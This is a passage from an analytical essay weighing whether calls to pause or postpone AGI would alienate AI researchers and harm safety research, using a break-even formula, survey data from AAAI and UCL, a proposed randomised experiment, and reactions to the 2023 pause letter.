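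A pause may not last very long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who ignored the pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a developer with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith concludes that an international agreement to control computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

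Carlsmith acknowledges the danger at the centre of the alienation objection. He says that restraint could do harm if badly judged efforts produce backlash or polarisation without making anyone safer. He seems more worried that an international regime would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up ground to authoritarian states. Unlike some advocates of a halt, he does not want the safety community to abandon technical research for campaigning. He publishes these views while working at Anthropic, which shows that one leading company tolerates some support for restraint among its staff. An outside campaign aimed at the company might be less welcome.

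An open letter to effective altruists and the AI safety community goes further and asks them to campaign energetically for a slowdown. Its author expects people who speak out to face ridicule and possibly lose jobs, funding and friends, and thinks they should accept this. The author also believes the public would listen. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and about two-thirds had not heard much about it, which left room to persuade them. The letter makes an exception for people inside the companies, who may have good reasons either to speak out or to keep quiet and push for caution internally.

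Yet the same author thinks the 2023 pause letter was "maximally provocative and minimally impactful", because it asked for only six months. A call like that would annoy nearly as many people as a more ambitious one and achieve much less. The quality of the argument matters too. One reader of a draft of Grace's essay, who still thought most of its arguments were good, later wrote that the efforts to slow AI they had seen since relied much more on rhetoric and often violated values they held dear. If people in the safety community react like this, AI researchers are unlikely to be more forgiving.

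### How much lost safety work a call could justify

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. The call is worth making if

p × B > (d − g) × v

where

- p is the chance that the call brings about a delay;
- B is the amount by which the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points;
- v is the amount by which all current safety work reduces that risk, also in percentage points;
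- d is the share of safety work lost because of resentment;
- g is the share gained because the threat of regulation raises spending.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety work reduces the risk by 5 percentage points and a delay would reduce it by another 4. On Carlsmith's figures, a delay of about four and a half years could do this if each year cut the risk from AI by 1 point but carried a 0.1-point risk of some other catastrophe (4.5 × 0.9 ≈ 4). If the call has a 2 per cent chance of success, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points, so it would break even at a net loss of 0.08 / 5 = 1.6 per cent of safety work. With a 10 per cent chance of success, it would break even at a net loss of 8 per cent.

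These results assume that a delay would certainly help. If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the expected benefit falls to a fifth of its size at the 60:40 odds discussed earlier, and to four-fifths at 90:10.

| Chance that the call brings a delay | Delay certain to help | 90:10 odds that it helps | 60:40 odds that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 8% | 6.4% | 1.6% |

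About 1,100 people work full-time on safety. If everyone's work is equally valuable, 1.6 per cent is the work of 18 people and 8 per cent is the work of 88. The 0.3 per cent in the top right-hand corner is the work of three or four people, so one company could wipe out the benefit by closing a small safety team.

The loss is uncertain. If there is a one-in-three chance that researchers retaliate, and retaliation would eliminate a tenth of all safety work, the expected loss is a little over 3 per cent. If regulatory pressure brings no gain, that loss is too large when the call has a 2 per cent chance of success, but acceptable when it has a 10 per cent chance and the delay is very likely to help. If Barten is right and g is larger than d, the call is worth making even if it never produces a delay, provided that a delay would not be harmful.

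The formula also helps explain why people who agree about AI researchers' likely reaction can disagree about the call, since the break-even loss depends on the ratio of B to v. Someone who thinks current safety work achieves almost nothing, and that only more time can save us, might set v at 1 and B at 10. Even with a 2 per cent chance of success, that person should be willing to lose a fifth of all safety work. With the same chance of success, someone who sets v at 20 and B at 1 should accept a loss of no more than 0.1 per cent. Much of the dispute about alienation may therefore be a dispute about how hard alignment is and whether present methods are working.

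Nobody knows p, B or v. There is no record of attempts to halt AGI from which to calculate p, and p could rise quickly if AI caused a disaster. B and v depend on how dangerous future systems will be and how much research can reduce that danger, and B could be negative. Researchers could learn something about d by asking AI researchers and watching what they do, and about g by studying company budgets, though they would have to separate the effect of one campaign from the effects of other events at the time.

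The formula also leaves out how its inputs affect one another. When p is very small, g probably is too, since companies respond only to threats they believe. Resentment that raises d would also lower B, because a delay depends on safety researchers using the time and AI researchers complying with it.

Advocates have the most control over d. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* urged people who thought the benefits of advocacy outweighed its downsides to look for ways of getting those benefits with fewer downsides. A narrower demand, a more careful argument, or a different choice of who makes the call might do that.

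## The proposal that a separate group make the call

If AI researchers would punish safety researchers for calling for a postponement, a separate group could make the call instead. This was Barten's first answer to Kokotajlo, and it was consistent with his search for "non-AI people" the year before. People who favour decoupling the two groups can agree that a call for postponement would anger AI researchers, and that safety research depends on their goodwill. They need only argue that the anger need not fall on people who took no part in the call.

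In the comments on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, Adam said he thought all safety researchers favoured a halt in some sense. Barten replied by describing the division of labour. He could imagine that safety researchers didn't call for a halt because they feared alienating AI researchers and the odds of getting a useful law were poor. People outside the field had no relationships with AI researchers to protect, so he asked why they should not explore something that looked difficult but might prevent a catastrophe.

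His idea that the group could campaign against existential risk in general had a precedent of sorts. A commenter who had followed these debates since the 1990s recalled that the circle around the Foresight Institute, an organisation known for its interest in nanotechnology, was split about evenly between people who worried most about AI and people who worried most about nanotechnology. The broad precautions they discussed were much the same for both. An AI researcher might take less offence at a group that treats AGI as one danger among several, because it is harder to mistake for a faction within her own field, but she would still notice that the group counts her work among those dangers.

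### Grace's question about "we"

Two years later, Grace reached the same idea by asking whom people mean by "we" when they worry that "we" will damage "our" relations with AI companies by asking for regulation. According to Grace, the speaker usually means the AI safety community, the United States, or themselves and perhaps their readers. These groups are a small part of humanity, and not obviously the part the speaker can influence most. If a course of action is bad for one of them, someone else may still be able to take it.

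She then grants, for the sake of argument, that AI researchers would see a campaign for a slowdown as a betrayal. She argues that it could be a betrayal only if the safety community ran the campaign, and that some of the many other people with a stake in the outcome could run it instead. She calls it "a huge oversight" to give up on every slowdown because of the downsides for one small group.

Grace applies the same reasoning to countries. Suppose the United States would pass laws against AI risk but holds back for fear that China would race ahead. Then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because the United States would agree. An American who thinks only about what America can do will miss this option.

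Her argument answers the charge of betrayal, but the alienation objection doesn't depend on that charge. Byrnes expected AI researchers to see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites, and people often form such opinions of a group because of what others have done for a similar cause. A nuclear plant engineer who is tired of anti-nuclear marches may be short with a colleague who reports a faulty valve, and the valve may go unrepaired as a result. This can happen even if the colleague has never marched and the engineer has no reason to feel betrayed.

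The commenter who remembered the 1990s had also objected to the word "we", but drew nearly the opposite lesson from Grace's. To the commenter, any question of the form "should we do X" was a danger sign, because it invites people to imagine that the world, or at least the "good guys", has a single will. No such body exists to adopt or enforce a halt. Grace and the commenter are both right that there is no single "we", which makes it easier to find someone who can ask for a halt without betraying anybody, but harder to get everyone to obey it.

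### What separation requires

A separate group needs its own people, money and name. If its director used to run a safety team, or its main donor also funds alignment research, AI researchers have some reason to treat the group as part of the AI safety field. Many people will see only the name, so a group that calls itself an AI safety organisation loses much of the benefit of being separate.

A separate group would also help only if AI researchers noticed the separation. Safety researchers know which organisations do experiments and which write to legislators, but an engineer who has never thought much about them may group them all together as "people who think AI will kill us". She has little reason to study the differences, and a journalist writing a headline has even less. An outsider who makes the case well will also probably cite insiders, which reveals the connection. When Barten was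 looking for allies, he read *Falter*, a 2019 book by the environmental writer Bill McKibben. He thought McKibben was the first person he had come across who saw the danger of AGI and did not rely on a technical solution. But McKibben's sources for the danger itself were Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, whom Barten did not count as supporters of postponement.

Safety researchers also have to be able to stay out of the argument. Once a campaign becomes prominent, colleagues and reporters will ask them whether they support it. Those who say yes will share the resentment, while those who say no will weaken the campaign and will be lying if they privately want a halt. Refusing to answer works for a while, but it invites the complaint that Leahy and Gabe made about people who hide their beliefs. If Adam was right about his colleagues, the honest answer for many would be something like "yes, if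 it could be done". Decoupling can therefore keep safety researchers from organising the campaign, which AI researchers would probably resent more than agreement with it, but it cannot conceal that some safety researchers agree with the campaigners.

Finally, the group has to know enough to ask for something sensible. The obvious way to learn enough is to hire people from safety research or consult them regularly, but either makes the group less separate.

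### The double bind

One commenter pointed out that whoever asks for postponement until AGI is safe has to answer two technical questions: what chance of irreparable harm is too high, and what the chance is for a particular system. The commenter expected it to take serious effort to have any answers in time, let alone answers that could persuade Congress. A group close to safety research would get the best advice available, but AI researchers would blame safety researchers if they thought the regulation was a mistake. Safety researchers could say they had no part in a more distant group's regulation, but that regulation would be more likely to be a mistake.

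The commenter who remembered the 1990s gave an example of the distant kind. A small organisation had campaigned for a version of the precautionary principle so sloppy that it would have stopped anyone from ever doing anything. This is one person's memory of an organisation whose name they had forgotten, but it is easy to see how this could happen.

Barten disputed that distance makes people's judgement worse. He had worked as an engineer and had seen engineers and scientists become less reliable about the risks of a subject as they got closer to it. He thought safety researchers would be convinced of the danger but would not be the best judges of their own remedies. He therefore proposed that an independent public body, like the Dutch environmental planning agency, estimate the risk. He thought his 1 per cent threshold would make the body's task easier, because it might not matter whether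 the true figure was 10 or 15 per cent.

A public agency would be a good choice to estimate the risk, but a government would create one only if it already took the danger seriously. Somebody would have to persuade the government first, and that person would face the double bind without the agency's help. The threshold is also more useful for starting a halt than for ending one. Estimates of 10 and 15 per cent would both justify stopping, but to end the halt, the agency would have to establish that the risk had fallen below 1 per cent, which would require detailed evidence from the companies and from alignment research.

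Grace instead accepts that the policy may be clumsy. She argues that obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work, and that ignorant regulation slows all sorts of activities every day, usually by accident. Opponents of genetic engineering have held it back without knowing how it works. She tentatively expects that even poorly aimed efforts to slow things related to AI would slow AI on balance.

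This may be true of a general slowdown. But postponement is supposed to buy time for alignment research, and a badly drafted rule could stop the experiments that alignment researchers need, or bind only the developers who were already careful. A blunt rule also threatens more researchers than a narrow one, so a separate group that doesn't understand the research could increase the resentment that decoupling is meant to contain.

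The dilemma is less severe than the commenter suggested, because safety researchers publish much of their work and a group can learn a good deal from it without being close to them. Safety researchers can also criticise a draft law in public, whoever proposed it, as experts in other fields do. Getting advice this way is slower than a private conversation and leaves out whatever the companies keep secret, but nobody has to hide it.

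### Who would join, and what else they could do

Another commenter thought the proposal failed on the questions of who the group was and whether it had any leverage, or any arguments that would persuade people who were not already convinced. The commenter argued that a group with neither would achieve nothing, and asked why a group that had them would not use that leverage to get more resources for AI safety instead.

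Barten took this as a point about scarce labour and answered that most people cannot contribute much to safety research. In theory they could take the best-paid job they can get and donate their earnings, but he did not expect many to do so. They could instead tell others about the danger and argue for postponement. He mentioned a project to teach children about AI safety that reportedly could not continue without $5,000, and he suspected that there were many more such opportunities. He also considered postponement more neglected than technical safety work. He thought an hour spent on postponement was probably worth more than an hour of technical work, except perhaps for a talented safety researcher.

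One commenter in the thread pointed out that being unable to do alignment research does not make someone good at politics. The commenter also warned that publicity could be dangerous, because a government that learns that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage may decide to build it first. Barten later acknowledged that attention to AGI's power could increase the risk in some ways. But in his experience, people often start to worry about AGI only after they grasp how powerful it could be, so he saw leading politicians' attention to it as a somewhat hopeful sign for a treaty.

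Barten's answer addresses the use of researchers' time better than the use of political influence. A retired teacher who writes to her representative takes no time away from alignment research. But she could ask for public money for safety research instead of a halt, and hardly any AI researcher would resent that. To prefer the halt, she has to believe either that extra money would not be enough without extra time, or that the threat of a halt would raise more money than a request for it, both of which Barten believed.

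### A group that safety researchers create for protection

Having a separate group make the call can also tempt safety researchers into deception. Several who want a halt but fear damaging their relations with AI companies might quietly help start a campaign under a different name, finding its director, introducing donors and commenting on drafts. The group would be formally separate, but they would have chosen that separation to mislead the people whose goodwill they want to keep.

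Safety researchers who secretly helped such a group would be taking a large risk. People change jobs between safety research and the AI companies, so somebody would probably talk. AI researchers would then blame safety researchers for the campaign and for hiding their part in it. They might reasonably wonder what else the same people had hidden, for example when reporting the results of a safety test. That doubt would hurt a field that needs others to trust its warnings enough to act on them.

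The limit of legitimate contact is less clear. Grace suggests that people who cannot act themselves should talk to someone who can, and a safety researcher who explains the danger to a trade unionist or a bishop has deceived nobody, even if the bishop then demands a halt. An open grant or a named adviser is also acceptable. A practical test is whether the people involved would be content to let AI researchers read a full account of the arrangement. Open links will bring safety researchers some resentment, but nobody can later expose those links as a secret.

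Barten passes this test. He came from outside the field and argued for decoupling on a public forum under his own name. He now directs the Existential Risk Observatory and announces his work on LessWrong (as otto.barten) and the Effective Altruism Forum (as Otto). That is honest, but a suspicious AI researcher could cite the 2020 post as proof that campaigners planned the separation for tactical reasons, and point out that the two groups still meet on the same websites.

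### How much separation is worth

The value of decoupling depends on the spillover. Call it s, and suppose that the damage to safety work is proportional to the resentment that reaches safety researchers. Without any gain from regulatory pressure, the break-even condition becomes

p × B > s × d × v

where p, B and v mean the same as before, and d is now the share of safety work that would be lost if safety researchers made the call themselves. When s is 1, separation makes no difference. When s is 0.25, three-quarters of the resentment stays with the campaigners.

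With the earlier illustrative figures (B = 4 points and v = 5), a call with a 2 per cent chance of success breaks even when d is 0.08 / (0.25 × 5) = 6.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent without separation.

| Spillover (s) | Tolerable d, 2% chance of delay | Tolerable d, 10% chance of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 80% |

The loss that safety research can bear is still 1.6 per cent in the first column, but it now takes four times as much hostility to cause it. This could easily decide whether the call is worth making. In the earlier example, the expected loss of a little over 3 per cent was too large for a call with a 2 per cent chance of success. If a separate group makes that call, it is worth making once s falls below about 0.48.

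Barten's two answers also reinforce each other. Companies that fear regulation have the same reason to spend more on safety no matter who calls for the regulation. If d is 4 per cent and s is 0.25, the loss is 1 per cent, and any larger gain from that spending leaves safety research better off, even if the campaign never wins a delay.

But separation may also change the other quantities. A group of outsiders may be less likely to succeed than well-known safety researchers, and may ask for a worse policy. If p and B both fall by half, the expected benefit falls to a quarter. A spillover of 0.25 only offsets this, so the tolerable d returns to 1.6 per cent. Cruder campaigners may also provoke more anger in total. If they provoke twice as much and a quarter of it spills over, safety researchers face half the anger they would have faced if they had made the call themselves.

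Secrecy does worse still. Suppose a hidden link keeps s at 0.25 while it stays hidden, but exposure would make AI researchers twice as angry with safety researchers as an open call would have. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, the expected spillover is

0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.775,

and the tolerable d falls from 6.4 to about 2.1 per cent. If the chance of exposure is above roughly 43 per cent, safety researchers would do less damage by making the call openly themselves.

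## What AI researchers say about halting or slowing AGI research

The calculations so far use made-up figures for how many AI researchers a call for postponement would antagonise. Surveys can replace a little of this guesswork. Most researchers who have answered them don't want a halt, though their answers depend a good deal on the question.

### The 70 per cent against a halt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked the most direct question about a pause when it surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 per cent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82 per cent thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. Of the 475 respondents,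 two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 52 per cent (70 + 82 − 100) opposed a halt but would accept public control of AGI built by companies. "Public control" could mean anything from strict licensing to nationalisation, and respondents probably interpreted it differently. Still, this majority isn't defending companies' right to build whatever they like. Most respondents work in universities, so public control of a company's AGI would affect them little, whereas a halt might stop their own research.

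The wording of the halt also matters. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal as stopping AGI research until there are methods for fully controlling the systems. This is stricter than Barten's condition, which would end the halt once an independent body put the risk below 1 per cent. A researcher who thinks no complex technology can be fully controlled would take the stricter proposal for a permanent ban.

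RTInsights adds that the majority either did not support a halt or believed nobody could enforce one. If so, the 70 per cent includes some people who might want AGI research to stop but don't think it can be stopped. Adam, the safety researcher who commented on Barten's post, held much the same view, and people like him have little reason to feel threatened by a call for postponement.

Other respondents may have seen no need for a halt yet. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite two more results from the survey: 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. AI systems have improved a great deal since these people answered, which was no later than March 2025, so some of them may now think that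 AGI is closer and that a halt is more urgent, or would sacrifice more.

It is also unclear how many people the 70 per cent represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose embodied AI, such as robots. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 55.63 and 60.62, match 89 and 97 people out of 160, so probably only about a third of the sample answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, even for a random sample.

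The sample was also self-selected. AAAI warns of this for the responses on embodied AI, and it must be true of those on AGI too. People with strong views about AGI were probably more likely to choose the topic, but those views could have been for or against a halt. The survey is decent evidence that most AI researchers oppose a halt on these terms, but it cannot establish whether the true figure is nearer 60 or 80 per cent.

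### How fast researchers want to go

Many more researchers answered a milder question. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was whether they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten disagreed and 29 per cent agreed, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side.

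The four in ten may not all support a slowdown, since someone happy with the present pace could also reject top speed. But their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers take any suggestion of restraint as an attack. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, so at least 31 per cent rejected top speed without thinking that AI does more harm than good. A campaigner who acknowledges AI's benefits has a better chance of persuading these respondents than one who dismisses those benefits.

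The researchers who answered may not be typical. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed replies from only 4.3 per cent of those invited. The survey was only in English, and the team expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to respond. Tech Brew points out that the researchers answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

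The year before, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, who disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Neither survey asked about a halt, but both suggest that researchers are divided over speed, whereas AAAI's 70 per cent alone might suggest that they are united against restraint.

#### What worries them most

The University College London team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6 per cent named malicious use and 9.9 per cent named other misuse. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Just 1.6 per cent worried most that AI was moving too fast, and 1 per cent that progress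 might stall or pause.

These figures can be reconciled with AI Impacts' survey, in which half the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent or more. A researcher can believe there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. The low ranking is still a problem for a campaign to postpone AGI, because researchers would have to give up a great deal to avert a danger that few of them put first.

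Of the University College London respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they also more often named existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who did not think AGI inevitable). Researchers who doubted that AGI was inevitable more often named hype as their main worry (10 per cent against 2 per cent).

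A call to postpone AGI could annoy researchers for opposite reasons. Some believe in AGI and want to reach it soon, which a postponement would prevent. Others think AGI is mostly marketing and may see the call as more hype. A narrower halt might reassure the first group if it left their own work alone, but it would not satisfy the skeptics. To persuade the skeptics, campaigners would have to explain why a system that does not exist is worth regulating.

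Many researchers seem to have mixed feelings about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, about 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 per cent were simply positive. The 41 per cent might be open to campaigners' calls for a halt if they believed the halt would end, because they could still get the benefits they expect.

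#### Which researchers answered

More than three-quarters of the University College London respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Most thought that the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities, so a campaign aimed at the largest companies might offend fewer of them than one against AI research in general. Respondents who worked in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI.

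This makes the survey more useful for some parts of Alexander's list than for others. It provides some evidence about the students and academics who might go into safety research, but much less about the people who control access to the newest models, since few of them were in the sample and their answers would barely affect results based on thousands of responses.

According to the team's full report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), AI researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, which means that they attribute public mistrust to ignorance. They want the public involved "downstream", where people use the technology, and not "upstream", where researchers decide what to build. Barten wanted outsiders to call for postponement, which would involve the public far upstream. Researchers may simply dismiss a call from people with no background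 in AI, which would make it less persuasive but might also do less damage to safety research than anger would.

### Opposition and resentment

None of these figures measures how many opponents of a halt would refuse to help safety researchers. If 70 per cent of researchers oppose a halt, and a tenth of them become unwilling to help with safety work when somebody calls for one, safety research loses the goodwill of 7 per cent of the field. If the other 30 per cent favour a halt, and the call makes a tenth of them more willing to help, the net loss is 4 per cent of the field. Some of the 30 per cent may have no opinion, but any estimate should still include the people the call might attract.

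Even a small minority of AI researchers could outnumber the people who work full-time on AI safety. The University College London team identified 165,226 people who had published AI papers over about four years. If 3 per cent of them strongly favoured a halt, that would be almost 5,000 people, more than four times the number who work full-time on safety. The AAAI survey is consistent with a share ten times as high.

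Researchers don't seem to resent every demand made in the name of safety, though the two survey results here don't measure support for a halt. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports a survey in which 51 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society rated 50 statements about what the companies should do. On average, they agreed with every statement, and 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let third parties audit it. The 92 leading experts invited to take part probably cared more about safety than most AI researchers do, and a company can adopt both measures while it continues to build AGI. In the AAAI survey, about 61 per cent of those who answered on ethics and safety supported regulation to make AI safer.

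There are also signs of hostility. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) writes that research on catastrophic risk and alignment often meets with scepticism, even from experts, and that the online debate is becoming tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Online insults are poor evidence of how most researchers behave at work, because the people who trade them are seldom typical. But they do suggest how an unpopular campaign might damage the whole safety field's reputation, since anyone who talks about extinction can be called a doomer, whatever they think of a halt.

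Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, came closer to the refusal that the objection predicts. He was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. If the framing of the questions was enough to make him refuse a request for his opinion, a campaign for a halt might lose more help. But he did not turn away from the subject altogether, and later served on the AAAI panel, whose report has a chapter on ethics and safety.

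His refusal also points to a weakness in these surveys. The researchers most irritated by talk of extinction are probably the least likely to answer questions about it, so a survey from a group known for worrying about extinction may miss the people whom a call for postponement would alienate. About one in seven of those invited answered AI Impacts' survey, and nobody knows how many of the others didn't respond for Dietterich's reason.

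The AAAI panel offers a historical explanation for the irritation. During several AI "winters", the field had promised too much and other computer scientists regarded it with suspicion, so AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Warnings that machines might take control clashed with that habit. Some of the hostility may therefore come from embarrassment at claims that sound like science fiction, rather than from a threatened livelihood or a fear of technophobia. The panel thinks recent progress has made some of this speculation less futuristic. If that is right, this source of hostility should weaken as AI improves, even as the financial reasons to oppose a halt grow.

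### An experiment that would test the objection

The objection is about the effects of calling for a postponement, so the best test is to present such a call to some researchers and not to others. This would also resemble the research on "respondents' behaviour" that Kokotajlo said could change his mind.

The experimenters would recruit people who publish on machine learning and assign them at random to one of three conditions:

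- **Safety call:** they read a short call to halt AGI research from an AI safety group.
- **Outside call:** they read the same words from a group with no ties to safety research, such as a trade union.
- **No call:** they read something of the same length about another subject.

Safety researchers who had no part in the call would then invite every participant to review a safety paper, join a project, or decide how much of a small research fund should go to safety. The invitations should be real, because saying you would review a paper is easier than reviewing one. They should also come some days later, from a different sender, so that participants don't guess the purpose and try to look fair-minded.

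Suppose that 40 per cent accept an offer after no call, 30 per cent after the safety call and 37 per cent after the outside call. A safety group's call then costs 10 percentage points of willingness, and an outside group's costs 3. The spillover is

s = (40 − 37) / (40 − 30) = 0.3,

so decoupling would remove 70 per cent of the damage. If more than 40 per cent accepted after the outside call, the outsiders would have helped safety researchers, perhaps by making them look moderate. If all three figures were about the same, the objection would be in trouble, at least for ordinary researchers.

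The difficulty is the number of people needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

participants. If 40 per cent would accept an offer after no call, the totals for all three conditions are as follows.

| Share who accept after the call | Relative loss of willingness | Participants needed |
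|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | about 1,060 |
| 35% | 12.5% | about 4,400 |
| 36.8% | 8% | about 10,900 |
| 39.4% | 1.6% | about 275,000 |

The last two rows use the break-even losses calculated earlier for calls with a 10 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of bringing a delay. An experiment with about as many participants as the University College London survey had respondents could detect a loss of one-eighth, but detecting a loss of 1.6 per cent would take more people than the 165,226 authors the team found. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the top conferences, and a sample of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points, from 40 to 26 per cent.

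Spillover is even harder to measure, because the effect is smaller and has to be estimated precisely. If a safety group loses 10 points by making the call and a quarter of that loss spills over, the experiment has to detect a fall of 2.5 points, which takes nearly 18,000 people. Recording exactly how participants divide a sum of money might reduce that number, since amounts carry more information than a yes or no. An experiment of realistic size could still show whether the damage is large. That would be worth knowing, because many people who raise the objection seem to expect large damage.

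The invitation should not mention existential risk, or people like Dietterich may decline before the experiment begins. A fourth condition, in which the safety group asks only for better testing, would also help. If that request turned researchers against AI safety as much as a call for a halt did, they would be objecting to the group itself, and asking for less would not help.

Even with enough participants, the experiment would measure only the effect of one more call for a pause, because most AI researchers have already heard one. Those who resent such calls most may have already made up their minds. A single page is also much weaker than a campaign that lasts for months and appears in the news, and the experimenters could not easily reproduce that pressure. They could repeat the offers six months later to see whether any effect had faded.

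An experiment would also provide little evidence about company leaders, because no random sample would include enough of them and they would be unlikely to reveal their intentions. Their actions after real calls for a pause are better evidence.

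## How AI researchers reacted to the public calls of 2023 to 2025

Between March 2023 and October 2025, people worried about AI made four public appeals that few AI researchers can have missed. Three asked for some kind of halt, which allows a rough comparison with the one that did not.

| Date | Organiser or author | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
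| March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, in TIME | An indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, backed by force if necessary |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, with no halt |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support |

The comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment because everyone heard the appeals at once, leaving no control group, and the first two came within days of each other.

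### The pause letter and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, though most people first saw it about a week later. It asked all AI companies for a public and verifiable pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also asked for more public money for technical safety research, and stated that it was not calling for a pause in AI development generally.

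The prominent AI researchers who signed the letter included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Future of Life Institute staff had consulted both of them when writing it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed (Fortune, 2023), as did some engineers at DeepMind (Computing, *1000 researchers, CEOs*).

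Within days, the institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. They came from all fields, but even if all of them had published on AI, they would have been less than 1 per cent of the 165,226 AI authors whom the University College London team later identified. People who didn't sign may have agreed, disagreed or never got round to signing, so the letter shows that some leading researchers wanted a pause, but not how many.

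Many readers also thought the institute had asked for more than it had. In the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, Russell complained that some people took the letter as a call to ban AI research. He saw it as a way to give slow-moving governments time to write rules for the most powerful models. This misunderstanding would make researchers whose work is far from AGI feel threatened, and it arose even though the letter explicitly said otherwise.

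### Researchers who reject the risk

The best-known opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In April 2023 they argued against the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

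In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun said his first reaction was that delaying research and development looked like "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the region's intellectual decline. He accepted regulation of products, such as governments impose on drugs and aircraft, but not of research.

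Later in the conversation, however, he said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and he seemed less sure that stopping product development would be wrong. The institute wanted to pause only work on systems beyond GPT-4, so his harshest criticism was of something it had not requested.

LeCun and Ng also thought the danger was remote. LeCun pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the industry still had no fully self-driving cars. He added that a person reading eight hours a day would need some 22,000 years to read the text used to train a language model. He concluded that machines did not learn as people do and were nowhere near human intelligence. He compared discussing how to make such intelligence safe to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car. Ng thought AGI might be 30 to 50 years away and that a six-month delay would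 therefore make little difference. He did not see how anyone could implement a voluntary pause, and he thought a law imposing one would be terrible innovation policy.

Both men held these views before the letter. LeCun cited an article he had written four years earlier with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that AI systems would have no desire to dominate people unless someone gave them one. As early as 2015, Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both would presumably have opposed a pause no matter who called for it.

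But the letter did make Ng more active. That month, in a message to his newsletter's readers titled *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he called the proposal a "wake-up call" and said he was disappointed that "we have let AI doomsayers get this far". He urged the AI community to stand up for what he considered a realistic view of the technology. This is good evidence for the first two predictions of the alienation objection, that researchers would feel threatened and would blame people who worry about AI. Ng criticized anyone who forecast that humanity might lose control of AI, not just people who wanted a pause, and that would include many safety researchers who had nothing to do with the letter.

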